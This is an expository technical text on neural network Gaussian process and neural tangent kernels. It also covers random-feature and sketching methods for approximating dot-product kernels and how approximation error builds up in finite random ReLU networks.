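Cho and Saul already had this recursion, which they justified by applying a kernel's feature map φ to its own output, as φ(φ(x)). In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) object that φ takes d-dimensional vectors but may return infinitely many numbers. Daniely and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it applies the dual activation to inner products in a space of any dimension. Their construction also covers networks with branches and local connections.

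### The NNGP kernel

The network's output is f(x) = w·h_L(x), where the weights w are also independent standard Gaussians. With the hidden layers fixed, the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances h_L(x)·h_L(x′), which approach Σ_L(t) as the width grows. In the limit, f is a Gaussian process, which means that any finite set of its values is jointly Gaussian. Its covariance Σ_L is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

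Radford Neal established the limit for one hidden layer in the mid-1990s, for a large class of networks. His argument did not give a formula for the covariance. Williams pointed this out in *Computing with infinite networks* and derived a formula for each of two kinds of units. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the limit to deep networks by letting the widths go to infinity one after another, starting with the first layer. Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together, at any rates. This is harder to prove because the units of a finite second layer all depend on the same random first layer, so they are not independent. Their theorem requires a continuous activation with |σ(z)| ≤ c + m|z| for constants c and m. ReLU satisfies this, but the exponential does not. With two layers of exponential units, the mean of f(x)² is infinite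 at every finite width.

Two procedures give the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with the NNGP kernel Σ_L and ridge λ. The first is to use the random network as a Bayesian prior, model the labels as its outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance λ, and predict with the posterior mean. The second is to freeze the hidden layers of a very wide network and fit only w, with the same ridge.

Matthews and colleagues tested the Bayesian version on networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. On five of six small datasets, sampling from the network's posterior gave nearly the same results as the Gaussian process. On the sixth, about the resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted clearly better. For one dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

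### The neural tangent kernel

If training also changes the hidden weights, f is no longer linear in the parameters. Collect all the weights in a vector θ and run gradient descent with very small steps on half the sum of squared errors. In training time τ, the parameters move at the rate −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x then changes at the rate

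df(x)/dτ = −Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named Θ the neural tangent kernel. Θ is a kernel because it is an inner product of feature vectors, which here are the gradients. Its value is random at initialization and generally changes during training.

In the limit of infinite width, it starts from a fixed function of t. For one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ wⱼσ(ωⱼ·x)/√D. The gradient with respect to w is h(x), which contributes κ(t). The gradient with respect to ωⱼ is wⱼσ′(ωⱼ·x)x/√D, so the hidden weights together contribute

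(x·x′) · (1/D) Σ wⱼ²σ′(ωⱼ·x)σ′(ωⱼ·x′) → tκ′(t),

because wⱼ² has mean 1 and is independent of ωⱼ, and κ′ is the dual of σ′. The NTK of this network is therefore κ(t) + tκ′(t).

With more layers, the same calculation applies to f(x) = Σ wⱼσ(uⱼ(x))/√D, where uⱼ is now a pre-activation in the last hidden layer. Each uⱼ is itself the output of a random network with one hidden layer fewer, so ∇uⱼ(x)·∇uⱼ(x′) approaches the NTK of that smaller network, K_{l−1}(t). Products of terms from two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The mean of σ′(uⱼ(x))σ′(uⱼ(x′)) is the dual of σ′ at Σ_{l−1}(t). For normalised ReLU this dual is κ₀, and the recursion, in the notation of Zandieh, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features*, is

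K_l = K_{l−1} · κ₀(Σ_{l−1}) + Σ_l,  K₀(t) = t.

The term Σ_l comes from the last layer's weights, and the product comes from all the weights below.

At t = 0, K₀ = 0 and hence K₁ = Σ₁ ≈ 0.318. For two layers, κ₀(0.318) ≈ 0.603, which gives

K₂ ≈ 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 ≈ 0.686.

For identical inputs, each layer adds 1, so K_L(1) = L + 1. A fair comparison between the two kernels therefore divides each by its value at t = 1:

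| ReLU hidden layers | NNGP kernel at t = 0 | NTK at t = 0 | NTK at t = 1 | NTK ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 2 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.686 | 3 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 1.060 | 4 | 0.265 |

The NNGP kernel equals 1 at t = 1, so its values at t = 0 are already ratios to its value at t = 1. Perpendicular inputs are therefore less similar under the NTK than under the NNGP kernel of the same network.

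For one hidden layer, *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Simon, Anand and DeWeese, 2022) writes the NNGP kernel as Σ b_k²tᵏ and the NTK as Σ (1 + k)b_k²tᵏ. Training the hidden weights multiplies the coefficient of degree k by 1 + k, which makes high-degree functions easier to fit relative to low-degree ones. The NTK is also less smooth at t = 1, where the ReLU version contains the square-root term of κ₀. By Bietti and Bach's rule, its eigenvalues for even k decay like k^(−d), compared with k^(−d−2) for the NNGP kernel. Any dot-product kernel Σ a_k tᵏ that is valid in all dimensions is the NTK of a network with one hidden layer if b_k = ±√(a_k/(1 + k)). Simon and colleagues built such networks with 262,144 hidden units, and the measured NTKs were close to the seven target kernels.

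### When the tangent kernel stays fixed

The kernel at the start of training remains useful because training barely changes it when the network is wide. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to ωⱼ contains a factor 1/√D, so over a fixed training time each pre-activation moves by an amount of order 1/√D. Each unit also enters f with a factor 1/√D. The hidden layer still learns, because the small changes in its D units together change f by an amount of order D · (1/√D) · (1/√D) = 1. At a width of 10,000, the output can change by order 1 while each pre-activation changes by order 1/100, so the values σ′(ωⱼ·x) and the kernel stay nearly the same.

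Jacot and colleagues proved that, as all the hidden widths go to infinity, the NTK stays at its initial limit for any fixed training time. Their proof assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, but they did not think the condition was strictly necessary. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) calls this setting of infinite width and bounded training time the NTK regime. More generally, a network is in the kernel regime if its weights move so little that it behaves like regression with its initial NTK.

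In that regime, the training errors follow a linear differential equation. The part of the error along an eigenvector of the NTK's Gram matrix K with eigenvalue μ shrinks like exp(−μτ). If K is invertible, the prediction eventually reaches

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ αᵢK_L(x·xᵢ),  α = K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ is the random function computed by the untrained network and, in the formula for α, the list of its values on the training inputs. Since f₀ has mean zero, averaging over many random starts leaves kernel regression with the NTK and no ridge. With biases, Jacot and colleagues proved that K is invertible for any distinct points on the sphere if the activation is Lipschitz and not a polynomial.

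The limit also assumes that the dataset and training time stay fixed as the width D grows, and that the output is scaled by 1/√D. If the factor were 1/D, each pre-activation would have to change by order 1 to change f by order 1, and the kernel would change during training. Infinite width alone therefore does not put a network in the kernel regime, and it is an empirical question whether trained networks of practical size are in it.

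### Unequal lengths

If the inputs differ in length, the pre-activations have variances ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² and covariance x·x′. As Lee and colleagues note, the kernel then depends only on these three numbers. For ReLU the lengths factor out, and both the NNGP kernel and the NTK have the normalised form ‖x‖‖x′‖κ(cos θ).

Most activations do not allow this. For units with the error function as activation, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and standard Gaussian weights without biases, the formula that Williams derived reduces to

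k(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(2x·x′ / √((1 + 2‖x‖²)(1 + 2‖x′‖²))).

For two inputs x and y of equal length at an angle of 60°, the ratio k(x, y)/k(x, x) is close to 0.5 when the inputs are very short, about 0.47 when they have unit length, and close to 0.33 when they are very long. Short inputs keep the units in the nearly linear middle of the curve, while long inputs push most units to −1 or +1, so they act like step units.

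Lengths can also change inside the network if σ is not normalised. The variance of the pre-activations then changes from layer to layer, so each layer needs the dual activation for its own variance. In image classification, Cho and Saul found that their multilayer kernels performed well only with ReLU in every layer above the first. They suspected, but did not prove, that this was because step units discard the lengths of their inputs and squared ReLU units distort them.

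Giving all inputs the same length avoids these complications. Rescaling alone discards the original length, but Simon and colleagues point out that appending an extra coordinate first preserves it. For example, (x, 1)/√(‖x‖² + 1) has unit length and still determines x.

### Biases

Random biases leave the kernel a function of t as long as the inputs have unit length. Daniely and colleagues give the weights variance 1 − β and the biases variance β, so that the pre-activations still have variance 1. Their covariance becomes (1 − β)t + β, and one layer has the kernel

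κ((1 − β)t + β).

For ReLU with β = 0.1, the kernel value for perpendicular inputs rises from 0.318 to 0.370. Biases also restore the odd powers missing from the ReLU kernel's power series. For example, expanding ((1 − β)t + β)⁴ produces every power up to t⁴ with a positive coefficient, including t³, which the kernel lacks without biases. If training also adjusts the biases, their gradients add terms to the NTK, and on the sphere these terms again depend only on t.

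A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals √β, with the other coordinates multiplied by √(1 − β). For inputs of different lengths, the ReLU kernel still factors in terms of these extended vectors, but not the original ones.

### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each unit of the first layer sees only a small patch of the input, such as a few neighbouring pixels. Suppose that x and x′ each consist of m patches of unit length, and let t_p be the inner product of their p-th patches. For one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, the construction of Daniely and colleagues gives

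k(x, x′) = κ((1/m) Σ κ(t_p)).

This kernel depends on the m individual inner products, not only on their average. Suppose m = 2 and the units are ReLUs. If each patch of x is perpendicular to the corresponding patch of x′, then t₁ = t₂ = 0 and the kernel value is κ₁(0.318) ≈ 0.494. If the first patches agree and the second are opposite, then t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1. The average is still zero, but the patch kernels are 1 and 0, so the value is κ₁(0.5) ≈ 0.609. A fully connected network with two hidden layers gives 0.494 for both pairs.

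The local structure also changes which functions have a small norm. Daniely and colleagues consider inputs with n coordinates, each +1 or −1, and functions of norm at most n^1.001. For large n, a fully connected layer can express products of two coordinates within this bound, but not products of three, whatever the activation. The roughly n³/6 products of three distinct coordinates share one eigenvalue, as the harmonics of one degree do on the sphere. If κ(1) = 1, this eigenvalue is at most about 6/n³, so each product has norm at least about n^1.5/√6. A convolutional ReLU layer with patches of slightly fewer than log n adjacent coordinates, followed by a fully connected layer, can express far more complicated functions of neighbouring coordinates within the same bound, including every ±1-valued function of one patch that stays the same when all its inputs change sign, and sums of n such functions.

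These limits hold as the number of channels, the units applied to each patch, grows. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) covers the corresponding Gaussian process limit. Convolutional networks usually apply the same weights to every patch, and many then average the results over all positions. For one such layer, the inner product of the averaged features approaches the mean of κ(x_p·x′_q) over all patches p of one input and q of the other, so a feature that moves to a different position still counts as a match.

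## Random features built from the kernel's power series

The activation of a layer of random units determines which kernel the layer approximates. To approximate a kernel chosen in advance, one can start from its power series, κ(t) = Σ a_k tᵏ. The exact feature map of each power (x·x′)ᵏ consists of all products of k coordinates. Most of the methods below compute random combinations of these products without computing every product individually.

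### Drawing a degree at random

Kar and Karnick call their construction random Maclaurin features, after the usual name for a power series around zero. One feature takes three steps:

1. Draw a degree N from 0, 1, 2, …, where N has probability p^−(N+1).
2. Draw N vectors ω₁, …, ω_N whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Set Z(x) = √(a_N p^(N+1)) · (ω₁·x)(ω₂·x)⋯(ω_N·x).

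The full map consists of D independent features, each divided by √D. The probabilities add up to 1 only for p = 2, the value that Kar and Karnick recommend. Any other p > 1 needs an extra normalising factor.

To see that the features have the right mean, note that E[ωᵢωⱼ] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Hence

E[(ω·x)(ω·x′)] = Σ xᵢx′ⱼE[ωᵢωⱼ] = x·x′.

The N vectors are independent, so for a fixed degree the product of the N factors has mean (x·x′)ᴺ. Averaging over the degree as well gives

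E[Z(x)Z(x′)] = Σ p^−(k+1) · a_k p^(k+1) · (x·x′)ᵏ = κ(x·x′).

The probabilities cancel, so many other distributions of N would also work. If the probabilities were proportional to the coefficients a_k, and a_k fell off like 1/k², the mean degree would be infinite, and so would the mean number of sign vectors per feature. With p = 2, a feature needs one sign vector on average.

### What the error bounds require

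Suppose that the absolute values of each input's coordinates add up to at most R. Then |ω·x| ≤ R for every sign vector, and

|Z(x)Z(x′)| ≤ a_N p^(N+1) R^(2N) ≤ C, with C = pκ(pR²).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a mean of independent bounded variables can stray from its expectation. From it, Kar and Karnick conclude that the probability of an error above ε at a given pair of inputs is at most

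2 exp(−Dε²/(8C²)).

For κ(t) = eᵗ, R = 1 and p = 2, the constant is C = 2e² ≈ 14.8. The bound then guarantees an error below 0.1 with 99% probability if we use 8C² ln(200)/0.01 ≈ 926,000 features.

This number is much larger than necessary. For a single pair, Hoeffding's inequality holds with 2 in place of 8, which reduces the requirement to about 231,000 features. The constant C is also too large, because it adds up the bounds for all degrees even though each feature has only one degree. The largest value of a_N 2^(N+1) is 4, at N = 1 and N = 2. Replacing C with 4 further reduces the requirement to about 17,000 features.

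Kar and Karnick also bound the error for all pairs at once. They cover the region with a fine grid of points, require an error of at most ε/2 at the grid points, and limit how fast the error can change in between. The probability that any pair has an error above ε is then at most

2(32RL/ε)^(2d) exp(−Dε²/(8C²)), with L = Rκ′(R²) + p²R√d κ′(pR²).

The required D is of order dC²/ε², times a logarithm. In ten dimensions, the same example needs about 37 million features.

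The condition on R is much stricter than unit length. A unit vector with d equal entries has R = √d, so for eᵗ on the unit sphere, C grows like exp(2d). *Compact Random Feature Maps* (Hamid, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) points out that for the kernel tᵏ on the sphere, the bound becomes informative only when D is of order d^(2k)/ε², which is far more than the number of entries in the exact feature map.

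### Compositions and early experiments

The construction extends to kernels of the form κ(k₀(x, x′)), where k₀ is any kernel with random features W, so that E[W(x)W(x′)] = k₀(x, x′). Replacing each factor ωⱼ·x with an independently drawn feature Wⱼ(x) leaves the proof of unbiasedness unchanged. The NNGP kernel of a deep network is such a composition, since every layer applies κ to the previous kernel. However, the bounds worsen quickly with nesting. If W(x)² never exceeds C_W, the new constant is pκ(pC_W). For exp(eᵗ), with the features above as W, C_W is 14.8 and the new constant is about 10¹³.

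In practice, a few hundred features often suffice. Kar and Karnick compared support vector machines that used the exact kernel (1 + t)¹⁰ with linear classifiers on random features, training on up to 20,000 examples. With p = 2, the basic scheme uses three quarters of its features for the first two terms of the series. Kar and Karnick also tried a variant that handles these terms exactly, by leaving the constant to the classifier's offset and appending the original inputs to the random features.

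| Dataset | Exact kernel | Random features only | Exact terms up to degree 1, random features above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-RNA | 95.2%, 144 s | 94.9%, 12 s (D = 500) | 93.8%, 0.6 s (D = 50) |
| Adult | 84.2%, 180 s | 84.7%, 21 s (D = 500) | 84.7%, 7 s (D = 100) |
| IJCNN | 98.4%, 164 s | 97.3%, 37 s (D = 1,000) | 92.3%, 5 s (D = 200) |
| Covertype | 77.4%, 161 s | 77.0%, 186 s (D = 1,000) | 75.5%, 4 s (D = 100) |

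The percentages are test accuracies and the times are for training. The exact and linear classifiers used different software, so the features may not account for the whole difference in speed. On Covertype, random features did not reduce training time, but they cut testing time from 1,654 to 237 seconds.

### Why high degrees are expensive

The variance of the approximate kernel is more informative than a worst-case bound. Fix a degree k, let x and x′ have unit length, and consider one feature, the product of k projections ωⱼ·x. Its contribution to the approximate kernel is a product of k independent factors (ωⱼ·x)(ωⱼ·x′). The mean square of the whole product is therefore Mᵏ, where M = E[(ω·x)²(ω·x′)²], and the variance is

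Mᵏ − t^(2k).

To find M for weights with mean 0 and variance 1, expand the two squares into a sum over four indices. A term has a nonzero mean only if the indices match in pairs. Pairing the two indices from x with each other, and likewise those from x′, gives ‖x‖²‖x′‖² = 1. The two ways of pairing an index from x with one from x′ give t² each. These three pairings all include the terms in which the four indices are equal, which therefore need a correction:

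M = 1 + 2t² + (m₄ − 3)s, with s = Σ xᵢ²x′ᵢ²,

where m₄ = E[ωᵢ⁴]. For Gaussian weights m₄ = 3, so M = 1 + 2t². For random signs m₄ = 1, the smallest possible value, so M = 1 + 2t² − 2s. Among real weights with independent entries, random signs are therefore optimal, as Wacker, Kanagawa and Filippone conclude in *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels*.

For two equal unit vectors, the variance of one degree-k Gaussian feature is 3ᵏ − 1, which is 8 at degree 2 and 59,048 at degree 10. The variance grows this quickly because, at x = x′, the feature contributes a product of k squared Gaussians. This product has mean 1, but for k = 10 its geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so nearly all draws are tiny and the average depends on a few very large ones. Less similar inputs have a smaller variance, but the kernel value shrinks even faster. At t = 0.5 and degree 10, the variance is about 58,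 so with 10,000 features the typical error is 0.076, while the true value is 0.001.

Random signs reduce the variance most when the inputs have a few dominant coordinates. If x = x′ has a single nonzero entry, then s = 1 and the variance is zero. If all d entries are equal, then s = 1/d and the variance is (3 − 2/d)ᵏ − 1, which is close to the Gaussian value when d is large.

Hamid and colleagues proved an error bound for Gaussian features on the sphere that does not involve d at all. For D ≥ 3 · 4^(k+2)/ε², the probability of an error of ε or more at a given pair is at most

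0.766ᵏ exp(−½(Dε²/11)^(1/(2k+2))).

The small outer exponent makes this bound weak at moderate confidence levels. At degree 2, it requires about 320 million features to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 99% probability. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the variance of 8, gives the same guarantee with only 80,000. The bound by Hamid and colleagues is better when the failure probability must be extremely small, for example to cover all pairs in a very large dataset.

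High degrees do little harm if their coefficients are small. In the series of eᵗ, the degree-10 term has coefficient 1/10!, so its variance is multiplied by less than 10⁻¹³ in the total. High degrees cause difficulty in kernels that give them substantial weight, such as t¹⁰ itself.

### Complex and structured projections

Complex weights remove one of the three pairings. Wacker and colleagues draw each weight uniformly from 1, −1, i and −i, and multiply z·x by the complex conjugate of z·x′. The mean is still x·x′, but E[zᵢ²] = 0 eliminates one of the two terms t², so that

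M = 1 + t² − s.

With complex Gaussian weights, M = 1 + t². For equal unit vectors the variance is then 2ᵏ − 1, which at degree 10 is 1,023 instead of 59,048. A complex feature consists of two real numbers, so a fairer comparison is with two real features, and the complex variance is still about 29 times smaller.

For sign-type weights, complex features have the lower variance when t² ≥ s. This is always the case if all coordinates are nonnegative, as they are for pixel intensities, word counts and the outputs of ReLU units. For perpendicular inputs, t = 0 and real signs have variance at least as low. Fitting a linear model to D complex features takes about four times as many operations as fitting one to D real features, and half as many as fitting one to 2D real features. Wacker and colleagues compared the two kinds at equal computing time in Gaussian process classification on Fashion-MNIST,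 a dataset of small pictures of clothing. In every comparison, the complex features approximated the exact posterior distribution at least as closely as the real ones.

Another improvement is to make the projections perpendicular to each other. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix with entries +1 and −1 whose columns are perpendicular. If d is a power of 2, multiplying x by such a matrix takes about d log d operations instead of d². Flipping the signs of the coordinates of x at random, multiplying by the matrix and shuffling the results gives d random sign projections. Repeating this k times with fresh signs and shuffles, and multiplying the k lists entry by entry, gives d features of degree k. Wacker and colleagues analyse this version of TensorSRHT (for "subsampled randomized Hadamard transform").

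Let V_k be the variance of one ordinary sign feature of degree k. If D is a multiple of d, the variance of the structured map is

(1/D) · [V_k − (d − 1)(t^(2k) − (t² − V₁/(d − 1))ᵏ)].

With perpendicular projections, the variance is zero at degree 1 because the projections reproduce the inner product exactly. At odd degrees it never exceeds the variance with independent signs, but at even degrees it can, for instance when t = 0.

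The variance falls noticeably only at low degrees. For equal vectors with equal entries and large d, the subtracted term is about 2k, so the bracket falls from 8 to 4 at degree 2 and from 26 to 20 at degree 3, but by only 20 out of about 59,000 at degree 10. The faster multiplication is useful at every degree. At high degrees, complex weights matter more, and they can be combined with TensorSRHT. Wacker and colleagues compared the real and complex versions of TensorSRHT on 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of four nonnegative datasets. The complex version had a lower variance for every pair in three datasets and for 97.8% of the pairs in the fourth, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

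### Dividing the features among the degrees

In Kar and Karnick's scheme, the number of features each degree receives is random, which adds to the variance from the random signs. For eᵗ at x = x′ = (1, 0, …, 0), every sign product is exact, but a single feature still has variance 1.1, entirely because its degree is random.

Wacker and colleagues fix the numbers in advance. They cut off the series at some degree m, compute the constant exactly, and give D_k features to degree k. The mean squared error, averaged over pairs of inputs from the data, is then

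Σ a_k²C_k/D_k + (squared error from the missing terms),

where C_k is the average variance of one feature of degree k. Since the variance formulas are explicit, a sample of the data is enough to estimate C_k. The algorithm starts with one feature per degree and repeatedly adds another wherever it reduces the sum most. For independent features this greedy method is optimal, because each term is a convex function of D_k. Wacker and colleagues repeat the procedure for every cut-off from 2 to 10 and keep the one with the smallest total error. For structured features they replace the variance with a convex substitute.

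If the D_k did not have to be whole numbers, the best choice would be D_k proportional to a_k√C_k. For eᵗ with Gaussian projections, and considering only pairs with x = x′ for simplicity, this gives 33% of the features to each of degrees 1 and 2, 20% to degree 3, 9% to degree 4, and about 4% to all higher degrees together. The variance is 17.9/D, compared with 42.4/D for random degrees with p = 2. Also computing degree 1 exactly reduces it to 7.9/D. Cutting off the series for eᵗ after degree 5 changes the kernel by at most 0.0016.

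The Fashion-MNIST experiments used the kernels (7/8 + t/8)ᵏ for k = 3, 7, 10 and 20, with 1,024 or 2,048 features. The optimised allocation, using real TensorSRHT, had a smaller error than choosing degrees at random in almost all cases, and a much smaller one at k = 3 and k = 20. Even at k = 20, the variance terms were similar up to degree 3 and then fell exponentially, so most of the features belong at low degrees.

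Truncating the series can make the approximation inaccurate for inputs far from the origin. For the Gaussian kernel on the whole space, the approximate value at x = x′ tends to zero as ‖x‖ grows, although the true value is always 1. A Gaussian process with the approximate kernel therefore underestimates the variance at such inputs. Wacker and colleagues suggest adding the missing variance back.

### TensorSketch

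Even with structured matrices, the methods so far build each feature as a separate product. Pham and Pagh's TensorSketch of 2013 instead distributes all dᵏ products of coordinates over D buckets. It builds on Count Sketch, which compresses a single vector by assigning each coordinate a random bucket and a random sign, then adding up the signed coordinates in each bucket. If x and x′ are compressed with the same buckets and signs, the inner product of the results has mean x·x′, because the random signs make the contributions of different coordinates that share a bucket cancel on average.

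For degree k, the method draws k independent Count Sketches. The product x_i x_j ⋯ goes into the bucket whose number is the sum of the k individual bucket numbers, modulo D, and its sign is the product of the k signs. With D = 8, for example, if the first sketch puts x₁ in bucket 3 and the second puts x₂ in bucket 6, then x₁x₂ goes into bucket 1. Adding bucket numbers amounts to multiplying polynomials whose coefficients are the contents of the buckets. The fast Fourier transform does this in about D log D operations, without listing the products. The whole computation takes about k(d + D log D) operations per input, or fewer if x has many zeros. For d = D = 1,000 and k = 3, that is roughly 33,000 operations, compared with 3 million for unstructured sign products.

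*Tensor Sketch* (2025), a revised version of Pham and Pagh's work, contains a new bound on the variance of the inner product of two sketches and reports running times orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods on large datasets. However, according to Ahle, Kapralov and colleagues in *Oblivious Sketching of High-Degree Polynomial Kernels* (2019), the known guarantees for TensorSketch require D to be of order 3ᵏ, where k is the degree, and some exponential growth in k is unavoidable. They also proved that products of random signs need D to be at least of order 3ᵏ log(n)/(kε²) to preserve the lengths of n vectors with high probability.

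On Fashion-MNIST, TensorSketch had smaller errors than real TensorSRHT at every degree except 3, but complex TensorSRHT outperformed TensorSketch at all four degrees.

### A tree of small sketches

The variance grows exponentially with k because the projections are multiplied before averaging. At x = x′, a squared Gaussian projection has mean 1 and mean square 3, so a product of k independent ones has mean square 3ᵏ. An average of m squared projections has mean square 1 + 2/m, and a product of k such averages has mean square (1 + 2/m)ᵏ ≈ 1 + 2k/m. For k = 10 and m = 1,000, the variance is about 0.02. Using the same 10,000 projections to form 1,000 separate products, then averaging them, gives a variance of about 59. However, the product of averages is an inner product of vectors with mᵏ entries.

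Ahle and colleagues avoid such long vectors by compressing after every multiplication. Suppose k = 8. They first use eight independent sketches to compress x into eight vectors of D numbers each, which they group into four pairs. Each pair has D² products of entries, and a degree-2 sketch such as TensorSketch reduces these to D numbers without computing each product. Repeating the pairing and sketching reduces the four resulting vectors to two, then to one. This tree of pairings uses seven degree-2 sketches, and the number grows in proportion to k.

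Each sketch in the tree slightly distorts lengths and inner products. Because the sketches are independent, their errors partly cancel. Ahle and colleagues proved that the total error grows only like √k, whereas it would be k times the individual error if all the distortions pointed in the same direction. A size D of order k/ε² therefore keeps the error for a pair of unit vectors below ε with 90% probability. Processing each input takes time k(D + d), up to logarithmic factors.

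Because the map is linear in the full list of dᵏ products, Ahle and colleagues can also prove spectral guarantees for whole Gram matrices. They apply it to the Gaussian kernel as well, by sketching each term of its series. For inputs of length at most r, the series must include terms up to a degree of order r² plus a logarithm of n, the ridge and the accuracy, so a sketch whose size grew exponentially with k would be impractical for large r.

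Complex weights and the tree are compatible, since Wacker and colleagues note that their complex features can serve as the small sketches inside it.

### Projecting up and then down

Hamid and colleagues use a simpler form of the same idea. They noticed that random features for polynomial kernels use their D dimensions poorly. They approximated the Gram matrix of the kernel (1 + t)⁷ on 1,000 MNIST images with random Maclaurin features and with TensorSketch, using 4,096 features each. Over most of the spectrum, the eigenvalues of both approximations were much smaller than the exact matrix's. A linear classifier trained on the random Maclaurin features gave most of them weights close to zero.

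The compact feature maps of Hamid and colleagues compute a large number D′ of random features, then reduce them to a much smaller number D with a linear random projection. In the MNIST example, D′ was 16,384. The projection cannot recover information lost in the first step, but it adds little error because its variance does not grow with the degree. For the kernel t⁷ with equal unit vectors and Gaussian weights, using 4,096 features directly gives a variance of 2,186/4,096 ≈ 0.53. With 16,384 features the variance is 0.13, and projecting them down to 4,096 adds less than 0.001. The final model is the same size, but its kernel estimate has about a quarter of the variance. Computing the extra features takes more time, which Hamid and colleagues reduce with Hadamard matrices. The variance still contains the factor 3ᵏ, but divided by D′ instead of D.

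### Features for inputs on the sphere

Bochner's theorem gives no distribution of frequencies for a polynomial kernel on the unit sphere. For their spherical random features, Pennington and colleagues (2015) instead optimise a distribution of frequencies so that its Fourier transform approximates the kernel at the distances that occur on the sphere. They then use sines and cosines as Rahimi and Recht did.

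Because the fit is not exact, the resulting features have a bias that adding more features cannot remove. But they involve no products of projections. Each frequency contributes cos(ω·(x − x′)), which lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1 at any degree. This variance is zero at x = x′, where products of Gaussian projections have their largest variance.

This difference affects accuracy on real data. For a polynomial kernel of degree 20, Wacker and colleagues report that their optimised allocation with TensorSRHT had lower kernel errors than spherical features in most cases. But spherical features were more accurate on Naval and Protein, two regression datasets in which many inputs nearly coincide after normalisation.

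The random Gegenbauer features of Han and colleagues have no such bias. They combine the Gegenbauer polynomials P_k of all degrees, using the eigenvalues μ_k and the numbers of harmonics N(d, k). For a uniformly random unit vector w, the feature is

ψ(w, x) = Σ √μ_k N(d, k) P_k(w·x).

The mean of ψ(w, x)ψ(w, x′) is κ(t), because products of Gegenbauer polynomials of different degrees average to zero over w. The method requires nonnegative eigenvalues, but not nonnegative power-series coefficients. All degrees use the same projection, so each feature is a fixed function of w·x, like a unit in a random network.

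For the kernel P_k alone, the variance of one feature is at most N(d, k) − 1, because |P_k| never exceeds 1. In low dimensions, this method gives much lower variance than Gaussian products. In three dimensions, N(3, k) = 2k + 1, and adding up the even degrees up to 10 shows that the variance for the kernel t¹⁰ is at most 65, compared with up to 59,048 for Gaussian products. In high dimensions the advantage disappears. As d grows, √N(d, k) P_k(w·x) approaches the Hermite polynomial H_k of a standard Gaussian variable, and the variance at x = x′ tends to 14 for degree 2 and 92 for degree 3, compared with 8 and 26 for products of independent Gaussian projections.

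### Cost, bias and variance

The table compares the methods for the kernel tᵏ and inputs of unit length, with s = Σ xᵢ²x′ᵢ² as before. Computation is given per input, without constant factors. For a general kernel, each method that works degree by degree also has either bias from cutting off the series or extra variance from drawing the degrees at random.

| Method | Operations | Bias | Variance |
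|---|---|---|---|
| Products of random signs | kdD | none | [(1 + 2t² − 2s)ᵏ − t^(2k)]/D |
| Products of complex signs | kdD | none | [(1 + t² − s)ᵏ − t^(2k)]/D |
| TensorSRHT, for D ≥ d | kD log d | none | close to that of independent signs at high degrees, zero at k = 1 if D is a multiple of d |
| TensorSketch | k(d + D log D) | none | up to order 3ᵏ/D |
| Tree of sketches | k(d + D), times logarithms | none | of order k/D |
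| Compact maps, with D′ > D | k D′ log d + D′ log D′ | none | that of the first map with D′ features, plus about 2/D or less |
| Spherical features, D frequencies | dD | error of the fitted distribution | at most 1/D, zero at x = x′ |
| Gegenbauer features | (d + k)D | none | small in low dimensions, above that of Gaussian products at x = x′ in high ones |

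## Random networks used as feature maps

The hidden layers of a finite network with frozen random weights also form a random feature map, which approximates the NNGP kernel. Any network that starts from random weights computes these features before training, so the approximation error also measures how far a network of practical width starts from its infinite-width limit.

### The error of one ReLU layer

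Each unit of a normalised ReLU layer contributes σ(U)σ(V) to the estimate of κ₁(t). For identical inputs, this product is 2U² when U is positive and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is ½ · 4E[U⁴] = 6, so its variance is 5. The average over D units therefore has variance 5/D. With 10,000 units the standard error is about 0.022. Reducing it to 0.01 requires 50,000 units.

Less similar inputs give smaller errors. Cho and Saul's formula for squared ReLU units provides the mean square of σ(U)σ(V) at any t, from which the variance per unit is

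(2/π)[3t√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)(1 + 2t²)] − κ₁(t)².

This equals 2.46 at t = 0.5 and 0.90 at t = 0. The error is exactly zero for opposite inputs, because no unit is active on both.

### How errors build up over layers

Because the output of a ReLU layer scales with its input, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/D. After L layers of equal width, the estimate at t = 1 has variance

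(1 + 5/D)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 5L/D.

For twenty layers of 1,000 units, this is 0.105, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The error depends on the ratio of depth to width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains this dependence for linear networks, using a similar product of independent factors.

If L/D is not small, the squared length is far from Gaussian, but its logarithm is a sum of many small independent terms. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that when a fixed vector is multiplied by a product of random matrices, the logarithm of the resulting length becomes Gaussian as the number and size of the matrices grow together. For 200 ReLU layers of 1,000 units, the squared length has mean 1 but a median of about e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61.

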